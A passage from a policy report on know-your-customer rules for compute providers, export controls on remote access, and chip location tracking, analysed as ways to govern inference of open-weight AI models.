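| Chips that owners will discard once new ones are plentiful | Unknown | Depends on rents, power and the supply of new chips |

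## Testing know-your-customer rules and provider monitoring

A regulator who can't count the machines that run open-weight models could instead require the companies that rent or sell those machines to identify their customers. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where a bank has to establish a customer's identity before it opens an account, keep records and report suspicious payments. Investigators can later use those records to trace money. KYC rules for computing would put similar duties on compute providers, and perhaps on hardware sellers.

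### How a check would work

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require providers to run such checks. Providers would identify customers above a threshold of computing power set by the government, keep records, and report only the high-risk customers to officials. The government would design the scheme with the industry, adjust the threshold over time and encourage other countries to adopt compatible rules.

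Egan and Heim meant the threshold to catch developers of frontier models and spare everyone else, so it is poorly suited to inference. If it were 10^26 operations, as in several American rules on training, eight of Nvidia's B200s would take about 175 years at their theoretical peak to reach it. That is the hardware on which imec ran GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, so a customer could rent such a machine and run the model for years without coming near the threshold.

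*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) gives providers a larger role, describing them as intermediaries that can secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. Verification includes checking identity, classifying workloads (as training or inference, for example) and adding up each customer's compute use. Enforcement can be as simple as closing an account.

Ansari points out that this is harder for inference. Training customers are few and large, and they commit to jobs that last for weeks. Inference providers receive a very large number of small requests, often from other programs.

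### Where the law stands in December 2026

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The rule would have required these companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers, however small the order, and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity check rests on a January 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect, so the department could still complete that part. It does not appear to have done so, and the proposal is not binding until it does.

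The Remote Access Security Act deals with a different gap. In 2009 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, concluded that the controls did not apply to providing computing power over a network. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it was not allowed to buy. The bill would let BIS require a licence before a foreign customer uses controlled hardware remotely, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

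U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) is the version the House passed on 12 January 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, and the bill authorises no new money for the work, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). In August the bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Senator David McCormick's companion bill went to the same committee in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

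BIS has meanwhile acted under its existing powers. In November, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on remote access through data centres in third countries, which applies immediately while the agency collects comments. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The duty also covers later transfers and changes of use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and in practice they now have to find out who owns their customers.

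"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 5,000. The threshold is about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s or 330 B200s. A Chinese company that rents one server with eight B200s to run GLM-5.2 would reach only 2.4% of the threshold, although other sanctions may still bar it as a customer. The rule works through exports and transfers of chips, so it appears to leave out data centres inside the United States, which the bill could cover.

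Some export licences already require KYC. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms for selling certain chips to China in January. The recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A data centre in China would be checking its own customers on behalf of the American government, which would have few ways to verify the checks.

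The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, is much weaker. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

All these measures target foreign users. An American who rents a server to run an open-weight model mostly has to satisfy the provider's own terms.

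### Renting chips, calling a model and buying hardware

People use "KYC for compute" for duties that would fall on different companies, and those companies don't have the same information.

| What the customer does | Who would check identity | What that company can record | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents chips and installs software on them | The cloud or hosting company | Name, payment, number of chips, hours, network traffic | The model, the prompts and the answers |
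| Sends requests to a model that a company hosts | The company that hosts the model | Account, prompts, answers, number of tokens | The people who use the customer's own product |
| Buys a card or a server | The shop or reseller | Name, address, serial number | Anything after the sale |

A company that hosts a model has the most information about its use, but keeps it only briefly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Google's standard period is 90 days, according to the vendor documents that Ansari collected. An investigator who starts work four months after a fraud may find an account but no prompts. Ansari also notes that these companies' account checks are not full know-your-customer checks, because they identify the account that sent a request, but not always the person or firm behind it.

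Some companies host open-weight models in this way too. If a home user sends a hard task to a hosted copy of GLM-5.2, the host can read that task but not what the user runs on their own gaming card. A rule that covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would miss these hosts, although they sell access to models only a few months behind.

### What a provider sees on a rented machine

When a customer rents a server, the provider hands over control of it. The customer copies a model's weights onto the disk, installs a program such as vLLM and sends prompts over an encrypted connection. The provider knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, because it bills for them. It can also measure electricity use and the volume of data going in and out.

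Those measurements can distinguish some workloads. Large training runs keep many chips busy for weeks, with constant data exchange between them, while inference usually rises and falls with demand. But the measurements don't reveal what a model writes. A model that writes fraudulent emails loads the chips in the same way as one that answers customers' questions, and Puri's figures show that the total amount of computing doesn't distinguish them either.

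Ansari's taxonomy includes a finer method for mixture-of-experts models, logging which experts each request uses. Coding, reasoning and recalling facts tend to use different experts, so the logs would give a rough idea of the type of work. No vendor Ansari examined offers this to customers. A customer who rents a machine runs the software that would keep the log, so they can remove the logging or choose a dense model, which has no experts.

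The user may also be someone other than the provider's customer. If a start-up rents 50 chips and sells a chatbot, the provider has no contact with the chatbot's thousands of users. Nor does it have contact with an attacker who sends work to someone else's exposed Ollama server.

Hosting firms face a similar problem when customers bring their own servers and pay only for space and power. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* advises hosting firms to check who owns each customer, ask for the GPUs' export papers and write audit rights into the contract. It also suggests having customers certify, and periodically recertify, that they will not use the service for military or surveillance AI. These steps give hosting firms grounds to end a contract, but almost all their evidence about the workload comes from the customer.

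### What closer monitoring would cost

To find out what a rented machine is doing, a provider would have to inspect its memory, intercept its traffic or require monitoring software on it. Any of these would expose prompts and answers to the provider, including the medical records, legal files and unpublished source code that many customers rent a whole machine to keep private.

Ansari considers this kind of monitoring legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. A bank reports an amount, a date and two names, whereas a prompt can contain anything a person might write in a letter. It is unsettled whether EU data protection law and American privacy laws would allow monitoring detailed enough to be useful, and the answer will differ between countries.

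Monitoring might also miss the customers with the most to hide, who could move to a provider in another country or buy a used server. It would then fall mainly on people who had no reason to leave. Caputo favours tracking inference compute but wants large companies, not users, to bear the burden. Recording chips, hours and payments above some size would fit that principle, but reading prompts on rented machines would not.

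Attestation may eventually offer a compromise, because a protected area of the chip could confirm which model is running without revealing the prompts. Ansari estimates that this is two to three years away for ordinary inference services, and notes that the law has no framework for requiring it in a form that protects privacy.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's taxonomy is the most systematic attempt so far to determine which inference controls are ready. It covers six mechanisms for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement, ranging from counting tokens and tracing accounts to filtering outputs, limiting request rates and suspending a customer. Ansari searched the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, as it stood in May 2026, for features that could support each mechanism.

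Ansari then gave each mechanism one of four ratings, choosing the more cautious one where the evidence was unclear. "Currently deployable" means that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" means two or three years of further work, "requires R&D" means five to ten, and "speculative" means that the mechanism exists only as an idea. Ansari rated fifteen mechanisms as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as requiring R&D and one as speculative.

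The "deployable" rating for the fifteen covers the commercial feature and doesn't certify that a regulator could rely on it. For example, reports of capability tests are rated deployable, although no vendor signs the results in a way that an outsider could check. One of the services that rating is based on, OpenAI's Evals platform, was due to shut down on 30 November 2026.

A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the second rater was more cautious. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That figure treats a one-step disagreement as less serious than a larger one. If every disagreement counts equally, kappa falls to 0.53. With only seven items, changing a single rating could move either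 figure a lot. The check shows that another reader can apply the rating scale, but not that all twenty ratings are right.

Ansari also judged each mechanism against opponents with different roles and resources. A user sends requests to someone else's service, while a deployer runs the model. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rated adequate against each opponent.

| Opponent's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
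|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High (a state, for example) | 3 | 0 |

Against the state-level deployer, seventeen mechanisms are rated inadequate and three partly effective: attestation, cryptographic signatures on the steps an AI agent takes, and rate limits. Even those three ratings seem too high for a state-backed group with its own cluster and an open-weight model. The group doesn't need a vendor's signature, and rate limits at Anthropic or Google don't slow machines that never contact those companies.

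Ansari left consumer hardware unrated because the ratings depend on vendors' documentation, and a home computer has no vendor operating it. That scope is reasonable, but it means "fifteen of twenty" describes only large commercial services. A home user could install an output filter or a sandbox, but could also delete it. Ansari would probably have rated none of the fifteen mechanisms deployable on a computer whose owner doesn't want them. For these machines, Ansari looks to controls on the hardware instead.

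### The five cases

The table assumes a fairly strong law, under which every compute provider must identify its customers, and professional resellers must identify buyers of whole servers.

| Case | Identify the holder? | Observe the use? | Stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm renting current chips from a large cloud | Yes | Only the amount and timing | Yes, by closing the account |
| A small hosting firm renting out older chips | Yes, if the firm does the checks properly | Only the amount and timing, if it keeps records | Yes, if someone alerts the firm |
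| The buyer of a used eight-GPU server | At a sale by a professional reseller, but not after a private resale | No | No, although the reseller can refuse the sale |
| A home user with one gaming card | No | No | No |
| A state-backed group with a diverted cluster | Probably only a front company | No | No |

Chip age makes no difference to the first two rows. A provider can switch off a rented V100 as easily as a rented B200, because it controls the building, the network and the power supply. KYC is therefore one of the few controls that can cover legacy hardware without changing the chip, as long as a provider owns the hardware.

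Small hosting firms are the weak point in know-your-customer rules. A large cloud company has lawyers, software for checking sanctions lists and a lot to lose, but a firm with 40 old servers may accept cryptocurrency from a customer it knows only by an email address. A law could exempt small firms to spare them the cost, but dishonest customers would then know which firms to use. A simpler duty, such as requiring a verified name and a traceable payment, might work better than either an exemption or the full procedures of a large cloud company.

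Few homes are suited to a used server, so some buyers will put theirs in a commercial data centre. The operator then has a contract with the owner and controls the server's power. If operators had to identify such customers, the rule would cover a server that the resale check had missed.

### Extending the duty to resellers

American export law already imposes some duties on people who handle used chips. Greenberg Traurig says that the controls follow a GPU for its whole life, and that a data-centre operator breaks the law by knowingly buying GPUs exported without a required licence. But a sale between American companies usually involves no export, so the reseller has little reason to ask how the buyer will use the server.

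Rules for other goods suggest how a wider duty might work. In the United States, buyers of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals turn into methamphetamine, must show identification and sign a log. A person may buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days from a shop. Cumulative limits make it harder to evade the rule with many small purchases, but only if each shop can see what the customer bought elsewhere. A limit on GPUs would likewise need a shared register, which would become a sensitive list of everyone who owns serious computing equipment.

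The EU's rules on chemicals for making explosives rely partly on the judgement of sellers and online marketplaces, which have to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. A chemical seller can be wary of a customer who can't explain what a large order is for. A server reseller has much less to go on, because a university, a start-up and a fraud ring could order the same machine and give the same explanation.

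The next choice is the size of purchase that triggers a check. Graphics memory is a better measure than price, which has varied widely, because it largely determines which models fit. Suppose the duty applied to anyone who buys more than 500 GB of it in a year:

- A server with eight 80 GB A100s has 640 GB, so its buyer would need a check.
- The same server with 40 GB cards has 320 GB and would escape.
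- Guo's workstation, which ran V4-Flash with one gaming card and 512 GB of system memory, has only 24 GB of graphics memory and would escape too.

Lowering the threshold to 300 GB would catch the smaller server, but also a film studio that buys ten RTX 5090s. No threshold would catch the fraud campaigns without also catching gamers. The largest political campaign that Puri modelled could run on two 16 GB V100s, which together have no more memory than one RTX 5090. A check on resellers makes sense only for finding people who can run large models at a useful speed.

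The burden of checking buyers looks modest for whole servers. If Core 4 Solutions sold its A100s as 1,200 separate servers and spent $50 checking each buyer, the checks would cost $60,000, or 0.1% of the asking price. The same $50 check would add 10% to the price of a $500 used gaming card, and the shop would have to collect identity documents from a very large number of people.

Private sales would remain a gap, as they are in American gun law. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run background checks, but not private owners who sell occasionally. Some states make private sellers go through a licensed dealer, and a country could require the same for large servers. The rule would be hard to enforce, because one small company can sell a server to another by bank transfer without anyone else knowing. Officials would probably learn of the sale only if they traced the machine for another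 reason and found that its registered buyer no longer had it.

However, reseller records would also help show where retired servers go. Even if resellers reported only totals, without names, a regulator could see whether the servers mostly go to hosting firms, where checks on providers cover them, or to owners with no provider. The regulator could then decide whether identifying every buyer was worth the trouble.

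### Why KYC is still worth having

Most large-scale inference probably runs on machines owned by cloud companies, hosting firms or AI developers. No reliable figure exists for the share, so this estimate rests on the economics. Matching one modern rack would take thousands of used servers, more than most people could buy, house and power. Someone who needs a great deal of output, or a fast answer from a very large model, will usually rent.

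A check on renters can therefore help even if everyone knows how to avoid it. An attacker who avoids it by moving from eight B200s to a much slower machine might not finish an exploit like those for Firefox until users have installed the update. The move would make almost no difference to someone committing fraud.

The check is also cheap to add, because providers already bill their customers and can already suspend them. It gives investigators a name to start from after an attack, and it lets a provider recognise a customer who opens a new account after their old one was closed. Both benefits are smaller if customers can use stolen identities or go through a middleman, as they do in banking.

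Ansari cites anti-money-laundering rules as a precedent. They show that checks on a very large number of transactions are feasible if the law clearly defines which companies must do them. The rules took more than thirty years to spread to over 200 jurisdictions, and they depend on international bodies that share information and review each country's performance. Computing has nothing comparable, and until it does, a customer who fails a check in one country can rent similar chips in another. The connection will usually be fast enough, because prompts and answers are only text.

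## Testing chip tracking

Chip tracking doesn't depend on a company that bills the user, as a customer check does, so in principle it could follow a server through several owners. Governments want it mainly to enforce export controls, by finding out whether a chip is in a country where it isn't allowed. To control inference, they would also need to know who holds a chip even when it is in a permitted country, and what the holder runs on it.

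### The smuggling that tracking is meant to catch

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025 is compatible with that figure, although it measures computing power instead of the number of chips.

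Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the total amount smuggled. Feldgoise says that nobody knows how much remains hidden. If half of all smuggling is undetected, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90% is undetected, it is ten times as much. These two totals differ by a factor of five, which is about as wide as Epoch's range.

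Chips are easy to divert because they often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace other purchases through universities and Southeast Asian ports. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a deal that sent more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

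In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any chip diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

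These estimates and cases all concern restricted chips that crossed a border. None involves one American company selling a used server to another, which is normally legal.

### How ping-based verification works

Ping-based location verification uses the fact that a signal needs time to travel. A check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
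2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which confirms which chip replied.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number is different every time, so nobody can store a signed reply in advance on a machine closer to the landmark. The conversion is

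maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip's owner has declared that it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A reply after 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China. (Radio links carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would put the limit at 1,500 km, which still excludes China.)

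A slow reply proves much less, because internet cables rarely follow a straight line and every piece of equipment on the way adds a delay. A chip in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection might also take 30 milliseconds. The reply time also includes the time the chip takes to sign the number. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km, but the landmark can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if the chip is known to be unable to sign faster. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a chip that fails the test needs further investigation.

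Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip has to lie inside the circle around each of them. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A single landmark could set a 32 km limit only if the reply came back within 0.32 milliseconds, so the landmark would have to be close to the data centre. A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore. The check confirms the country, and often the region, but an address has to come from other records.

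GPS is more precise than measuring delays, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore favours measuring delays, which it considers precise enough for export controls. However, no method is secure against every adversary. Voltgrid News reports a warning that an adversary with enough resources could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

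### Which generations can answer

To give a useful reply, a chip needs a key that its owner can't copy, firmware that signs with that key, and a network connection. The owner also has to install the software, either willingly or because someone forces them to.

Nvidia sells a version of this as Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as an optional tool. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the tool estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The company said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and would let customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, the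 American export-control agency. It gave no start date or list of chip models.

A hundred thousand GPUs is a small share of the world's stock. If all of them were B200s, they would equal about 230,000 H100s, or roughly 1.5% of the more than 15 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's count for January 2026.

The oldest chips are the least likely to be able to prove where they are:

| Chips | What is known about signed location checks |
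|---|---|
| Vera Rubin and Blackwell, including the B200 | Nvidia's tool supports the attestation it relies on |
| Hopper, including the H100 | A demonstration succeeded on H100s, but Nvidia's tool reportedly doesn't support attestation on them |
| Ampere, including the A100 | No known demonstration |
| Volta, including the V100 | No known demonstration |
| Gaming cards | Nvidia describes the tool's coverage only in terms of data-centre GPUs |

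Whether the H100 can be tracked depends partly on a commercial decision. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show that the necessary key is already inside the processors. If so, tracking them would require a firmware update but no new hardware. An A100 probably can't give equivalent proof, whatever software its owner installs, because Nvidia first offered confidential computing, the group of security features behind this type of attestation, with the later Hopper generation.

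An older server could still run a program that reports its serial numbers and network delays, which might help an honest company track its inventory. But without a signature from a key inside the chip, an outsider can't tell whether the report came from that server or from another computer.

A missing reply is also hard to interpret when chips are old. The owner may have switched the machine off, put it in storage, sold it for parts or disconnected it from the internet for security reasons, or the chip may have failed. The operators of the Delta supercomputer replaced H100s at a rate of 0.82% a year. At that rate, about 8,200 chips in a fleet of a million would fail and stop replying each year. Technicians can account for dead chips in a large data centre, but nobody has that job for a server that has been resold several times.

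### How CSET compared the methods

In October 2026, CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Tavenner reports that the paper examined five categories of tracking method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and attempts to infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

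The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. An owner who controls the camera or the inventory software can presumably influence what the regulator sees. They recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

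To compare the two methods that passed, they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

That result is strong within the range of assumptions that the researchers chose. The number of scenarios adds less confidence than it may seem to, because each combines assumed values rather than observations of real smuggling. Detections per dollar measure value for money, so a method could rank first while finding only a small share of the missing chips. Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations and that inspections should supplement them, especially when investigators follow up a lead. Location checks would make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise considers it unknowable how much smuggling they would deter.

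Pings work on hardware already in use only if the chip can sign a reply. If it can't, spending more on pings won't help, and physical inspection is the only remaining method that met CSET's criteria.

Inspections suit large sites much better than single servers. Suppose a visit costs $10,000. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, that is $1 per chip. For one used server with eight A100s, it is $1,250 per chip, a large share of the chip's value. The inspector would also need to know that the server's owner exists.

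### What the Chip Security Act covers

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching bill in the House. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is the most detailed recent version, which Huizenga offered in June 2026 to add to the annual defence bill.

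The bill would require the Commerce Department to ensure that every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country has a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to show reliably whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other country the department names.

The bill covers chips in certain export-control categories, chiefly 3A090, and similar products. Under BIS's October 2023 rules, a chip falls into the top tier of 3A090 if its total processing performance is at least 4,800. The A100 scores about 5,000 and just qualifies. The V100 scores about 2,000, so it appears to be outside the bill altogether. Some gaming cards score higher than the A100, but the bill excludes chips that their makers don't design or market for data centres. It also excludes CPUs, so a server that runs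 a model from system memory wouldn't be covered because of its CPUs.

The text lists several mechanisms and lets the department vary them by region and by company:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- pings from a trusted landmark server;
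- any other method that the department decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The U.S. House of Representatives' earlier *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined a mechanism in one sentence and gave no such examples. The longer list makes the bill easier to apply to old chips, because an auditor can count A100s that can't produce cryptographic signatures. But it also makes it easier for a company to comply formally without its chips being reliably tracked. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a "periodic" audit can be announced in advance, which would let a company move or borrow hardware before the inspectors arrive. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, notes that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason.

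### Earlier sales and domestic resale

The duty depends on a chip changing hands or crossing a border. American export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, so some sales of used hardware would fall under the bill. Here is how the June text seems to apply to several ordinary events after the final rule takes effect:

| Event | Does the duty apply? |
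|---|---|
| Nvidia ships new B300s to a cloud company in Malaysia | Yes |
| A Malaysian company keeps using A100s that it bought in 2022 | No |
| It sells those A100s to another Malaysian company | Yes, as an in-country transfer |
| An American cloud company sells used A100s to an American hosting firm | No |
| An American reseller ships used A100s to Thailand | Yes, as an export |
| The same reseller ships V100s to Thailand | Apparently not, because they are below the threshold |
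| A shop sells a gaming card, in any country | No |

A separate clause would let the department verify the owner and location of any covered chip that "has been exported", keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, and demand the necessary information from people involved in its sale, distribution or physical security. The clause has no cut-off date, so it seems to include chips that left the United States before the law existed. The department "may" use these powers but would not have to, whereas Rehman would make the record compulsory.

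The text says that nothing in it directs the department to apply any requirement to covered chips inside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of recently shipped computing power is there. That hardware would not have to be tracked while it stays in the country.

### Deadlines and progress in Congress

The department would have 210 days after the bill became law to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the final rule would be due at the end of 2027. The department would assess possible improvements by the end of 2028 and have up to two more years to require them. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms.

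The wording has also become looser. The text that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under the June text, the rule "may include" that duty. Without it, a company that discovered chips were missing would have no obligation under this law to report them. The department could also waive any requirement if it found, among other things, that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness.

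In July, supporters wanted to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) calls the plan a new escalation in the technological rivalry. Congress almost always passes the defence bill, so attaching a measure to it greatly improves that measure's chances. Negotiators were still working on the text in mid-November. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which cites Politico. His support was significant, but lawmakers were still asking for the measures to be included, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

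### The dispute over feasibility

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill. They called its tracking requirements burdensome and wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. Critics of the original 180-day deadline said that a major change to a chip's design usually takes two or three years.

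Nvidia was concerned that foreign customers might come to see American chips as surveillance devices and buy from Huawei or another competitor. Chinese officials had questioned whether Nvidia's chips contained hidden controls, and the company replied that they had no "kill switches" or back doors.

Supporters answer that tracking doesn't need a new chip design. IAPS considers it feasible to add delay-based checks with software alone, and expects them to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In one estimate, IAPS says a systematic rollout could take as little as six months. The landmarks in the H100 demonstration ran on Google's ordinary cloud service, so a verifier may not need to build many servers of its own. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also describes a range of methods that governments could introduce in about a year.

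The cost estimates don't fully agree. Transformer attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The lower figure may describe a smaller system. Even $12.5 million a year is only $125 per chip annually for a fleet of 100,000, less than 1% of the price of a used H100.

Nvidia's private view seems to have been closer to the supporters'. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, the company told Foster privately that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. The announcement two weeks later is firmer evidence than this secondhand account, since Nvidia would be unlikely to make a tool compulsory for foreign cloud companies if it thought the tool couldn't work.

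The June text also addresses several of the original complaints. It doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or a feature that restricts where a chip works. This makes the bill cheaper to implement and less alarming to customers. It also means that old chips without a protected key will never have to be retrofitted with one.

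The industry's doubts about tracking remain reasonable for older and scattered machines. Nvidia can make tracking a condition of sale for neoclouds because they want to buy its next generation of chips. A hosting firm that relies on used V100s may never buy anything from Nvidia, so Nvidia has little to withhold from it. A government could require tracking by law, but it would first have to find the firm.

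### Knowing where a chip is and what it runs

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore sends the same signed reply whether it serves an American company's regional customers or belongs to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in Malaysia, and a ping would correctly show that the chips are there. Detecting the rental requires a customer check, like the one under the BIS rule on remote access, so neither kind of check can replace the other.

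A location check does not reveal which model the chip is running. The chip signs a random number, which takes a moment and is unrelated to its other work. Fleet Intelligence also collects telemetry, but that reveals no more about what a model writes than a hosting company's own measurements do. A feature that signs a statement about a machine's software would provide different information and require more from the chip.

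Location checks cannot work as a general control on inference, because they detect a violation only if there is somewhere the chip is not allowed to be. Export controls create such places. But if the owner of a used server in Ohio runs an open-weight model there, the server's location breaks no rule, and even a perfectly accurate tracker would detect no violation.

A government could try to use location tracking to detect changes of ownership within the country. If a server moved from a data centre in Virginia to a town in Texas, that would suggest someone had sold it. But the tracking is accurate to 20 miles at best, so it would miss a sale across town. It would also flag companies that moved their own equipment, and someone would have to investigate each alert. A register would identify owners more directly, although it would depend on people reporting their sales.

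Chip tracking is harder to defend for gaming cards. Millions of private computers would have to respond to regular checks from an official server, and the state would learn roughly where their owners live, but not which computers ran a language model.

### The five cases

The table is based on the assumptions that the June text becomes law and that the Commerce Department pings chips that can respond, uses audits for the rest, and keeps the optional record of exported chips.

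| Case | Identify the holder? | Observe the use? | Stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm renting current chips from a large cloud | Only the cloud company, and only abroad | No | No |
| A small hosting firm renting out older chips | Abroad, if the chips are covered and the record is accurate; in the United States, no | No | No |
| The buyer of a used eight-GPU server | Abroad, if the seller reports the transfer; in the United States, no | No | No |
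| A home user with one gaming card | No | No | No |
| A state-backed group with a diverted cluster | The last declared holder, but probably not the group | No | No |

The age of the chips matters for tracking, though it didn't affect whether a cloud company could identify a customer. A small hosting firm in Malaysia with H100s could eventually answer pings if Nvidia extended its tool. With A100s it would need audits, and with V100s it would probably have no duty.

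Tracking is most useful for detecting diverted clusters, as its designers intended. Suppose a distributor in Malaysia declares 1,000 new B300s at a site near Kuala Lumpur, and none ever answers a ping from Singapore. BIS would have a reason to send an inspector within weeks, instead of learning about the shipment from a newspaper a year later. The inspector might find an empty office, but the investigation could lead to the people who arranged the sale and prevent the next one.

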